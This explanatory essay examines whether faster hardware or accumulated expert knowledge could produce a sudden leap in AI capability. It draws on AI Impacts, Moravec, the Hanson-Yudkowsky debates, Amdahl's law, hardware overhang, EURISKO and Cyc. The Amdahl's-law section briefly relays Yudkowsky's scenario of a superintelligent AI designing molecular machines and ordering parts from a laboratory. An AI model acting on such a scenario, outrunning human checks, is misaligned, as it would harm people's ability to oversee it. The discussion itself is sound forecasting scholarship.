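# Can Faster Computing or Accumulated Expert Systems Explain a Sudden Leap in AI Capability?

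## What a sudden leap is and what could cause one

A sudden leap in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in capability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. On most measures, AI has improved in fairly regular steps over several decades. The best chess program gains some rating points each year, for example, and an image classifier makes somewhat fewer errors than its predecessor. People who discuss sudden leaps usually have in mind the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual work that a person can do, and then the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

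Whether AI capability leaps or climbs steadily matters for planning. If it climbs steadily, rivals stay close to one another and society meets each new problem in a mild form first. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, links a leap to one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others, or to a single deployment that matters more than everything around it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, doubts that a large leap is coming but treats the question as open.

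Those who expect a sudden leap disagree about what would cause it. Some point to faster computing, some to accumulated knowledge and specialised programs, and some to a new idea about how thinking works.

### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts measures a leap, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Its standard example comes from chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings. The gap between two programs' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The top rating had risen quite evenly since the 1980s, then jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years of progress at the previous rate.

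Suppose the best score on a test stands at 60 and has been rising by 2 points a year. A year later, a new release scores 80. The 20-point gain equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the one year that passed, so the discontinuity is nine years. Because of this subtraction, catching up after a delay doesn't count as a leap. If a field stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once, the discontinuity is zero.

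The size of a leap depends on the earlier rate of progress. If the same score had been rising by a tenth of a point a year, those 20 points would have equaled 200 years of progress. AI Impacts also requires at least two earlier data points, since without them there is no trend to depart from, and it excludes cases where a quantity goes from zero to something. The first scooter, for example, represented infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters, but that result isn't informative.

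AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. The chess jump doesn't reach the moderate threshold. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* lowers the estimate to four years and dates the jump to 2008. A one-year discrepancy in an unusually regular series gives a fair idea of how precise these figures are.

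A ten-year threshold may also be too demanding for current AI. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, a single model would have to score about 140 points above the trend. For comparison, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, released in September 2024. A two-year leap could disrupt many plans, but it would not count as even moderate on the scale AI Impacts drew up for ships, bridges and explosives.

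### Level, growth rate and fast continuous progress

In the invented case, the score rose from 60 to 80 in a year. If it then goes back to gaining 2 points a year, the leap was in level, and the new trend line runs parallel to the old one, nine years ahead of it. Suppose instead that no release stands out, but the yearly gain rises from 2 points to 5 and stays there, which is a rise in growth rate. After one year the score is only 65, compared with 80 in the first case. Both reach 90 after six years, and the faster trend stays ahead from then on.

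A leap in level and the start of faster progress are easy to confuse while they are happening, because a single high point on a graph could be either. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts does not change its estimate of the trend after one surprising data point, but after two in a row it generally starts a new, steeper trend at the third. Sometimes a leap in level turns out to be the start of a faster period. *Discontinuous progress in history*, by AI Impacts, describes this pattern in the height of the Egyptian pyramids, beginning with the Pyramid of Djoser.

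The growth rate of AI capability may have risen recently, when the first reasoning models appeared. These are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen 14 points a year since then, while models without that training have advanced at 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several measures at about the same time, though possibly a smaller one on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

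Progress can also be very fast without a break. If the yearly gain starts at 2 points and grows by half every year, it goes from 2 to 3 to 4.5, and ten years after the start the score is gaining about 115 points a year. Each year's gain still follows from the earlier curve. The usual reason to expect something like this is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. AI Impacts notes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it could feel much like one from the outside. A continuous path, however steep, differs mainly in giving people more warning, because somewhat weaker systems come first and people can watch them.

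Whether an advance counts as a sudden leap can depend on the curve an analyst fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was expected to grow exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. Using a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage itself keeps rising, AI Impacts puts the ship 11 or 13 years ahead.

### Why the choice of metric matters

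Whether a new technology counts as a sudden leap depends on what is measured, because a new machine rarely improves everything at once. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed. Possible measures include the cotton a worker gins in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of gins in use and the number of injuries they cause. A new gin might greatly change one of these figures and barely change another. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. They were roughly 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but the weak evidence available shows no clear advance in energy per dollar.

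AI capability is also hard to measure because, unlike weight, it has no natural unit. An index that merges many test scores gets its scale from the statistical model behind it, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 100 to 110. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this point to the 2024 acceleration. It argues that two indices that bend upward together may share a measurement flaw, in which case they do not confirm each other. The essay does not show that they share one, but the possibility is a reason to prefer metrics that mean something by themselves, such as cost, time taken or games won.

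Even with an agreed metric, the size of a leap depends on whose earlier models define the trend. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, around seven months ahead of trend. Whether it is ahead of trend in general capability is less clear. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam in which the model departs from the trend for Anthropic's own models but not from the trend across all companies. Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI on the index Naam used and had now moved slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the comparison means much.

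### Compute, training and running

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers and a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. The numbers start out close to random. During training, a computer works through a huge number of examples, calculates how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the model means calculating outputs with the trained numbers, without changing them.

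AI Impacts adds a stage before training and running a model: the search for a design worth training. It says this search takes much more computation than training one system, and training takes much more than running it, so anyone with enough hardware to train a model can run many copies of it. As a hypothetical example, if training uses 10,000 chips and one copy of the finished model needs ten, the same chips can later run a thousand copies at once. Extra compute can therefore go into training a bigger model, running more copies, or letting each copy work longer on a problem, as reasoning models do.

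### The three proposed causes

A child learning to read illustrates each cause. Suppose the child recognises a few hundred words by their shape, as people recognise a logo.

A speed improvement in AI means running the same or similar methods faster, for longer or in more copies, without changing how they work. It is like a child reading the same pages in half the time, or several such children reading a chapter each.

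An AI system grows by accumulation when its builders add knowledge, skills or specialised components to it, much as a child memorises fifty more words every week.

Then one day the child grasps that letters stand for sounds, and can read words that nobody has taught them. The equivalent in AI is an insight, a new idea about how to build or train a thinking system that earlier methods could not match with more speed or knowledge alone.

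Real advances seldom have a single cause. AI Impacts analyzes one example, the chess jump, using a 2013 report by Katja Grace. Around the time of the jump, the Swedish association moved some of its programs to a much faster computer with eight times the memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a huge jump. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, the average gain among programs on the Swedish list. Faster hardware and better software each seem to have contributed a large part of the Swedish jump. The ratings cannot show whether the better software used a new idea or only more chess knowledge.

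### How an expert system worked

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, accumulation in AI meant expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in one field by applying facts and rules written down from human experts. MYCIN, one of the best-known examples, advised physicians on which drugs to prescribe for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the Stanford team that built it, describes two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the information the program has been given about its subject, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the general machinery that applies those rules.

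Two invented rules about a car are enough to show the mechanism:

- Rule 1: IF the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is low.
- Rule 2: IF the battery is low AND the engine will not start, THEN charge the battery.

Suppose a driver reports dim headlights and an engine that will not start. The inference engine compares these facts with the IF part of each rule. Rule 2 cannot apply yet because the program has no facts about the battery. Rule 1 does apply, so it "fires", and the program adds "the battery is low" to its stock of facts. Both conditions of Rule 2 now hold, so it fires too, and the program concludes that the driver should charge the battery. It needs both rules to get from the headlights to that conclusion. This is forward chaining. MYCIN mostly chained backward, starting from a goal. A program that chained backward here would start with whether the driver should charge the battery.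 It could use Rule 2 to recommend charging if the battery were low, and Rule 1 to establish that the battery was low if the headlights were dim, so it would ask about the headlights.

Real rules were more detailed. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, gives one from PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. If the patient has at least mild airway obstruction and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume pass set thresholds, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.9, for emphysema. PUFF had 55 such rules, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford drew from a single specialist in under 50 hours of conversation. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with expert ones about 90 to 100 percent of the time. The group reused MYCIN's inference engine and replaced the rules about infections with rules about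 lungs. All of PUFF's skill in diagnosing lung disease came from this added knowledge, and it had no skill in other fields.

### The two debates

Much of the argument over leaps goes back to two exchanges, both involving the economist Robin Hanson. The first was about the "singularity", a term the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had used since the 1980s for the upheaval he expected once intelligence greater than human exists. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, which drew people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. The magazine *Extropy Online* published the discussion that autumn,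 as Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, announced in *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online* (1998).

Ten years later, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the narrower question of whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "go foom" in their shorthand. By then Hanson was teaching economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was working full time on how to make a self-improving AI safe. Their posts began in November 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the two debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson held that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders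 and users, while Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign itself would not have to wait for those insights.

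## The case that faster computing is enough

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how many ideas a powerful AI would need and who would find them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced. His adviser in the 1970s, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy's joke that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". As McCarthy's student, Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that.

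### Thirty years at one MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990 computing became far cheaper, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), because research groups kept buying cheaper machines and ended up with many more of them. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) lists $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

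After 1990 the price of a research computer levelled off and its power began to climb, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993, over 100 in 1997 and 1,000 in 2000. Robots began to succeed at tasks they had failed at for decades. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, mentions robots that mapped unfamiliar offices, vehicles that drove across entire countries with little help, and personal computers that recognised speech. He thinks the extra computing power explains why these advances came when they did.

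Moravec estimates the computing power a human-level machine would need by starting from the retina, which checks about a million patches of an image for edges and movement ten times a second. A vision program needs a hundred or more instructions for each check, so the retina does the work of roughly 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. A single data-centre chip now does more operations per second than that, although they are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted.

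Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it depends on the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a rough model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same, while the price of computing halves every year. Their workstations would reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If funders dismissed seven-eighths of the researchers and spent the savings on hardware, the rest would have machines that fast by year 17. If they kept only ten researchers, it would happen by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, since many depend on luck and so few people would have fewer chances to get lucky.

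Moravec also conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, his own figure for a human brain. He thought computing power sets the pace of AI progress under ordinary conditions, but he did not expect a sudden increase to produce human-level AI straight away.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because these fields seemed to need more processing power than was available, and had worked instead on problems where programs seemed to know too little. Moravec agreed that human intuition depends on terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as on fast processing, so the 1990s revival is weaker evidence for AI as a whole than for perception and games. In the same exchange Anders Sandberg, a commentator interested in neural simulation, argued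 that the brain estimate could be up to a hundred times too low. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it then did, even that error would delay the date by only about seven years.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI shows that general methods able to use ever more computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Adding what researchers know about a problem helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and much more computing.

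Chess is one of his main cases. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. This dismayed researchers who had spent years building an understanding of chess into their programs. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced most hand-designed features with neural networks that learn their own features.

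These cases are better evidence for computation over hand-written knowledge than for computation over new ideas. People still had to devise the statistical models for speech and the self-play method for Go, and Sutton says that cheap computation helped once researchers had found a way to use it. Moravec similarly attributes progress in chess to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, along with a handful of good ideas that people picked out by trial and error.

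The scaling hypothesis is the view that researchers already have the ideas they need for neural networks. Once they find a design that keeps improving as it grows, they can train larger versions on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* bases the case on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020 and that was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people, including Gwern, had expected the gains from size to shrink, but the gains did not shrink. In a follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent".

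The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the first step of the enthusiasts' argument, which is that a model's error in predicting text will keep falling with more compute and data, and that this requires no new concepts, except perhaps in hardware. The essay predicts that the models' abstract reasoning will stay weak compared with their other abilities and will achieve little. That prediction has held up poorly, but this doesn't show that size alone was enough, because today's reasoning models also depend on training to work through problems, which GPT-3 did not have.

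Even if the scaling hypothesis is right, it does not directly predict a leap. When error falls smoothly as compute rises, a large jump in capability requires either a large jump in compute, as with GPT-3, or a skill that appears only above a certain model size.

### Minds that think faster

Another argument for speed starts with an AI that already thinks roughly as well as a person. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) writes that animals can often adapt only as fast as natural selection, which tries things out in the world over many generations. People can test a plan in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects computers to run such simulations much faster still, and thinks the difference will be as great as the one between people and other animals.

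Bostrom later called this kind of mind a speed superintelligence. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, defines it as a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works far more quickly. Bostrom's example, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a simulated human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

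For at least some tasks, one mind running ten times faster is more useful than ten minds working side by side. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who thought and acted ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only slightly quicker than one.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the difference by what he calls serial causal depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before people discovered electricity. Intel could afford to hire twice as many researchers, but evidently doesn't expect that to make new chips arrive twice as fast. Human brains are poor at long sequences of steps, since a neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. By Yudkowsky's count,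 if people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, the longest possible conversation would contain about a trillion statements. In one day, an ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps, though each was far simpler than a statement.

### The fast dog and the fast insects

Vinge himself doubted that speed would be enough. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind on a faster clock, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity concept, Max More turned this into an objection. He wrote that a very fast dog still cannot play chess or solve differential equations, and that a very fast human would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He thought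 that millions of such minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements but no radical break, since human scientists already divide problems among themselves and have not yet worked out how to make anyone much smarter.

Serial depth partly answers More. A research community can divide up only the work that doesn't have to happen in order, so a thousand scientists working for a year are a poor substitute for one scientist with a thousand years. But greater serial depth helps only if the mind being sped up is already good enough to make the discoveries, and the dog example puts that in doubt.

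Chislenko made a similar objection about hardware. He wrote that if programmers can model a small insect today and have a million times the memory and processing speed in forty years, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need improved design methods, whether people invented them or computers evolved them automatically.

Moravec expected machines to get past the insect stage in small steps, as animals did, and thought this path "demands no great theories or insights". He imagined robots with the processing power of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey. But his robots also change in ways that Chislenko would probably have called better designs. The mouse-like ones can learn from reward and punishment, and the monkey-like ones can rehearse actions in a simulated world, which Moravec expected to take thousands of programmers to build.

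A stronger reply is that developers now usually use extra compute to train larger models for longer, as well as to run finished models faster. This training changes what a model can do even when the training method stays the same. Vinge allowed for something like this in a parenthetical remark that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed. The dog and insect objections are therefore persuasive against speeding up a fixed mind, but much less persuasive against using the same compute to train a new one. How far training can improve models without a change of method remains an open question.

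### Recursive Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People often use it loosely to mean that computers double in speed. In 1996, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the computers themselves did the research.

Suppose AI researchers as capable as human ones take over chip design, and that they need two years to double the speed of computers. They then move to the new machines and think twice as fast. The next doubling takes another two years of their own time, but only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

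2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The series never exceeds four, because each term is half of what remains before the total reaches four. By this arithmetic, computers become infinitely fast after four years. The tenth doubling, including the time to manufacture the chips, would have to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes.

In an email to the Extropians list headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why a doubling should always take two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996), writing later that day under the same heading, thought the first point didn't matter because extra speed would be enough once machines matched human intelligence. But he agreed with the second. Engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate chips, and the number of engineers had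 grown too, so the two-year doubling time already included a good deal of feedback. Kitchen expected that AI designers might shorten the doubling time, but that it would remain constant.

Hanson added in 1998 that engineers' tools had improved for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder. The four-year result depends heavily on how fast the problems get harder. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much subjective work as the last, the series adds up to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and computers keep doubling in speed every two calendar years indefinitely.

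In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this process, in which machines design faster machines, a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines designing more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other, but they would work well together. Chalmers imagines that each generation of machines needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If that could continue indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

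When Hanson criticised the four-year calculation in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He thought it left out the most important factors, above all improvements in intelligence. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. An AI could improve its own methods or spread to existing computers much sooner than anyone could build a new chip factory. The speed of individual processors had also hardly risen since 2004.

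### The parts that stay slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a research project that lasts 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment. If the thinking goes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, and the project takes 10.9. Overall, it runs about 9 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 10 days of waiting, so the gain can never exceed 10.

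The writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in general terms. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of reading guides, summarises him as arguing that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes soon hold it back. How soon they do so depends on the field. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers and particle physicists book every minute on their instruments, so thinking faster would mostly leave them more frustrated. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer there than equipment. A 100-fold speed-up in thinking makes the whole job about 50 times faster if thinking is 99 percent of the work, but less than twice as fast if it is half.

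By the same reasoning, computing speed under recursive Moore's law would not reach infinity but would still grow very fast. Suppose manufacturing takes 10 percent of the original two-year cycle, or about ten weeks, and never speeds up.

| Total speed-up | At the old pace | If everything speeds up | If 10% of the cycle does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years | 3.75 years |
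| 1,024 times | 20 years | just under 4 years | 5.6 years |
| about a million times | 40 years | just under 4 years | 7.6 years |

In the last column, the doubling time settles at about ten weeks. Computers would reach a thousandfold speed-up more than fourteen years ahead of the old trend. A bottleneck of this size would rule out a mathematical singularity, but not a sudden leap in hardware.

Yudkowsky expects that if slow instruments held up fast-thinking researchers, people would invest in faster instruments. He admits that instruments take longer to build than programs take to write, and that this delay could prevent an explosion over very short periods. He suggested that an AI could get around the delay by working out proteins' shapes by calculation alone, which he thought would let it design molecular machines and order the parts from a laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted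 the shapes of most single proteins well since 2020, but this has not led to molecular factories. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing a superintelligence, but it does suggest that predicting protein shapes was not the main bottleneck.

### A jump in output or faster growth

Hanson objected in 1998 that a speed-up in computing gives a one-time jump in economic output. Quicker calculations make some kinds of production cheaper, and the economy grows to a new level, but there is no obvious reason for it to keep growing faster afterwards. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent a year, and faster computing raises output by an extra 30 percent. The economy gains almost nine years of growth at once, then goes back to growing by 3 percent a year.

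This is a good reply to someone who expects a runaway, but a weaker one to someone who expects a sudden leap, since a one-time gain of that size would be a leap, or close to it. For growth to speed up as well, the extra output has to produce further speed-ups, as it does in Yudkowsky's loop. Hanson accepted that growth rates may rise as the world economy gets larger, but pointed out that this had been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect more than the existing acceleration.

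History also supported Hanson's view, since processor speeds had risen enormously during the twentieth century with little increase in the rate of economic progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, replied that computers might matter only above a threshold. In 1998 their total power was tiny compared with that of all human brains. He thought it plausible that if computers acquired problem-solving methods as good as human ones, and their total power then grew to thousands or millions of times humanity's, problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their then-current rate, output might double only every two years.

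Finney's threshold explains why decades of faster processors could have had little effect. But it is hard to test in advance, because a small effect so far is consistent with either a threshold still ahead or no threshold. His argument also depends on computers having methods comparable to human ones, which faster hardware alone does not provide.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when enough computing power has already built up for a new method to use as soon as it is found. Steady progress in hardware could then produce an abrupt jump in capability.

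Suppose that nobody yet knows how to build a human-level AI, but that running one would take 1,000 chips. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep making chips for other purposes. If somebody finds the method when the world has 1,000 suitable chips, only one copy of the AI can run. If the discovery comes years later, when there are 10 million, the program's owners can run 10,000 copies as soon as they get access to the chips, without waiting for new factories. A later discovery therefore produces a bigger jump, because more chips already exist.

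The main premise, from Vinge's 1993 essay, is that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. He expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts. Yudkowsky describes how the jump might happen. A research group has a design that can already improve itself to some extent, and another group, excited by the early results, runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, that is about 33 years of hardware progress in one step.

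Not all of the world's hardware would be usable, however, because a new method can use an overhang only on machines that suit it. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a company that built highly parallel computers, and tried to run his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that, after half a dozen approaches, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

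There may also be little hardware to spare. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI will need a large share of the world's computing power when it first works, which would make it hard to speed up. He finds this plausible, but notes that such a system would probably use inefficient methods and gain a lot from better ones. If a new algorithm does the same work with a tenth of the compute, the chips already in use can run ten times as many copies.

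This is closer to the situation of AI companies today, which build huge clusters of chips specifically to train their largest models. Any overhang now probably comes less from idle machines than from the fact that training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. In either case, the computing power can be available for years without producing a leap, because the timing depends on when somebody finds the method. The hardware affects how large the leap is.

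## The case that accumulated knowledge and specialised systems are enough

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, expected computing time to be the main limit on EURISKO, a program he wrote to discover new ideas by itself. After it had run for several thousand hours, he decided that the real problem was its lack of knowledge. He concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they start with so little knowledge, and spent the rest of his career trying to supply it.

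### EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program by Lenat that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM began with about 100 simple concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It made new concepts by altering short pieces of code. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that this worked because short pieces of code in the language he used often correspond to useful mathematical ideas. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the alterations stopped producing much of value, and AM could not invent new heuristics to guide them.

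EURISKO could alter its heuristics as well as its concepts. Lenat split each heuristic into many labelled pieces, averaging about 3 lines of code instead of 60, so a small change usually produced another sensible rule.

Lenat tried EURISKO on a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. He typed in 146 concepts describing the game. EURISKO simulated battles, compared each winning fleet with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet. One rule was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The program started with 20 large ships and ended with 96, most heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. This fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules,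 and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent. After about every 12 hours of running time, he went through its output, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. The program had little judgement of its own. It once produced a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed, and this rule was among the first it deleted.

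In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat estimates that EURISKO knew about ten thousand things, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He argues that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a system that knows little has few places to start learning from. This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving EURISKO a thousand times more knowledge. In 1983 Lenat had put more weight on finding the right form for writing down concepts. Yudkowsky later examined the program and concluded that it lacked insight.

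### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, whose group had built the lung-disease program PUFF, turned the lesson into a general theory. The knowledge principle of Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, holds that a system performs difficult tasks well mainly because of what it knows about the particular field, including its facts, methods and rules of thumb. Their main example is DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, each added body of knowledge left fewer structures to consider:

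| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that a computer 43 million times faster could have searched the original list in the same time. Asking chemists how they solved the problem was easier, and it could be done in 1965.

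The last row also illustrates their claim that "difficult tasks succumb nonlinearly to knowledge". The three rows before it together shrink the list about 40-fold, while the last row shrinks it a million-fold. This partly reflects the order of the rows, since the big drop would have come earlier if the programmers had added the magnetic resonance rules earlier. But Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the same pattern in general, with each new piece of knowledge worth more than the one before until the program is about as good as an ordinary practitioner. After that, they expected new pieces to cover mostly rare cases. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules would be enough to reach an ordinary practitioner's level in many practical tasks.

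They also proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated reasoning method that researchers have yet to discover. They thought deduction, analogy and generalisation were already understood well enough, and that a strategy for choosing among them is just more knowledge. McCarthy held almost exactly the opposite view, that AI still needed discoveries from people like Newton and Einstein.

### Breadth and the crossover

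Expert systems were brittle, working well inside their field but failing absurdly just outside it. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, a skin-disease program might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People do better because they can fall back on general knowledge, such as the fact that only living things catch diseases. They can also draw analogies from distant subjects. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, imagine a stuck doctor who begins to think of the illness as an invading army, which suggests containing it.

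The breadth hypothesis is that behaving intelligently in unexpected situations often requires both of these abilities, and therefore an enormous range of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the knowledge principle.

Lenat had begun to build such a store in 1984, in a project called Cyc. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author had assumed readers already knew. For example, if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that under a million entries would make a significant difference, and that writing them would cost about $50 million and take 200 person-years of work over roughly ten years. They reached one estimate of the number of entries by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles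 by 30 entries each. Another came from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who supposed that people store about four lasting memories an hour until they grow up, or roughly 800,000 in total.

After that, the system would learn by reading. People can type in knowledge at about the same speed however much the system already knows. Reading speeds up as the system learns, because understanding a text requires background knowledge, and a system with more of it can understand more. Reading therefore overtakes typing at a point called the crossover. Much later, when the system has learned everything people can tell it, it has to make discoveries of its own.

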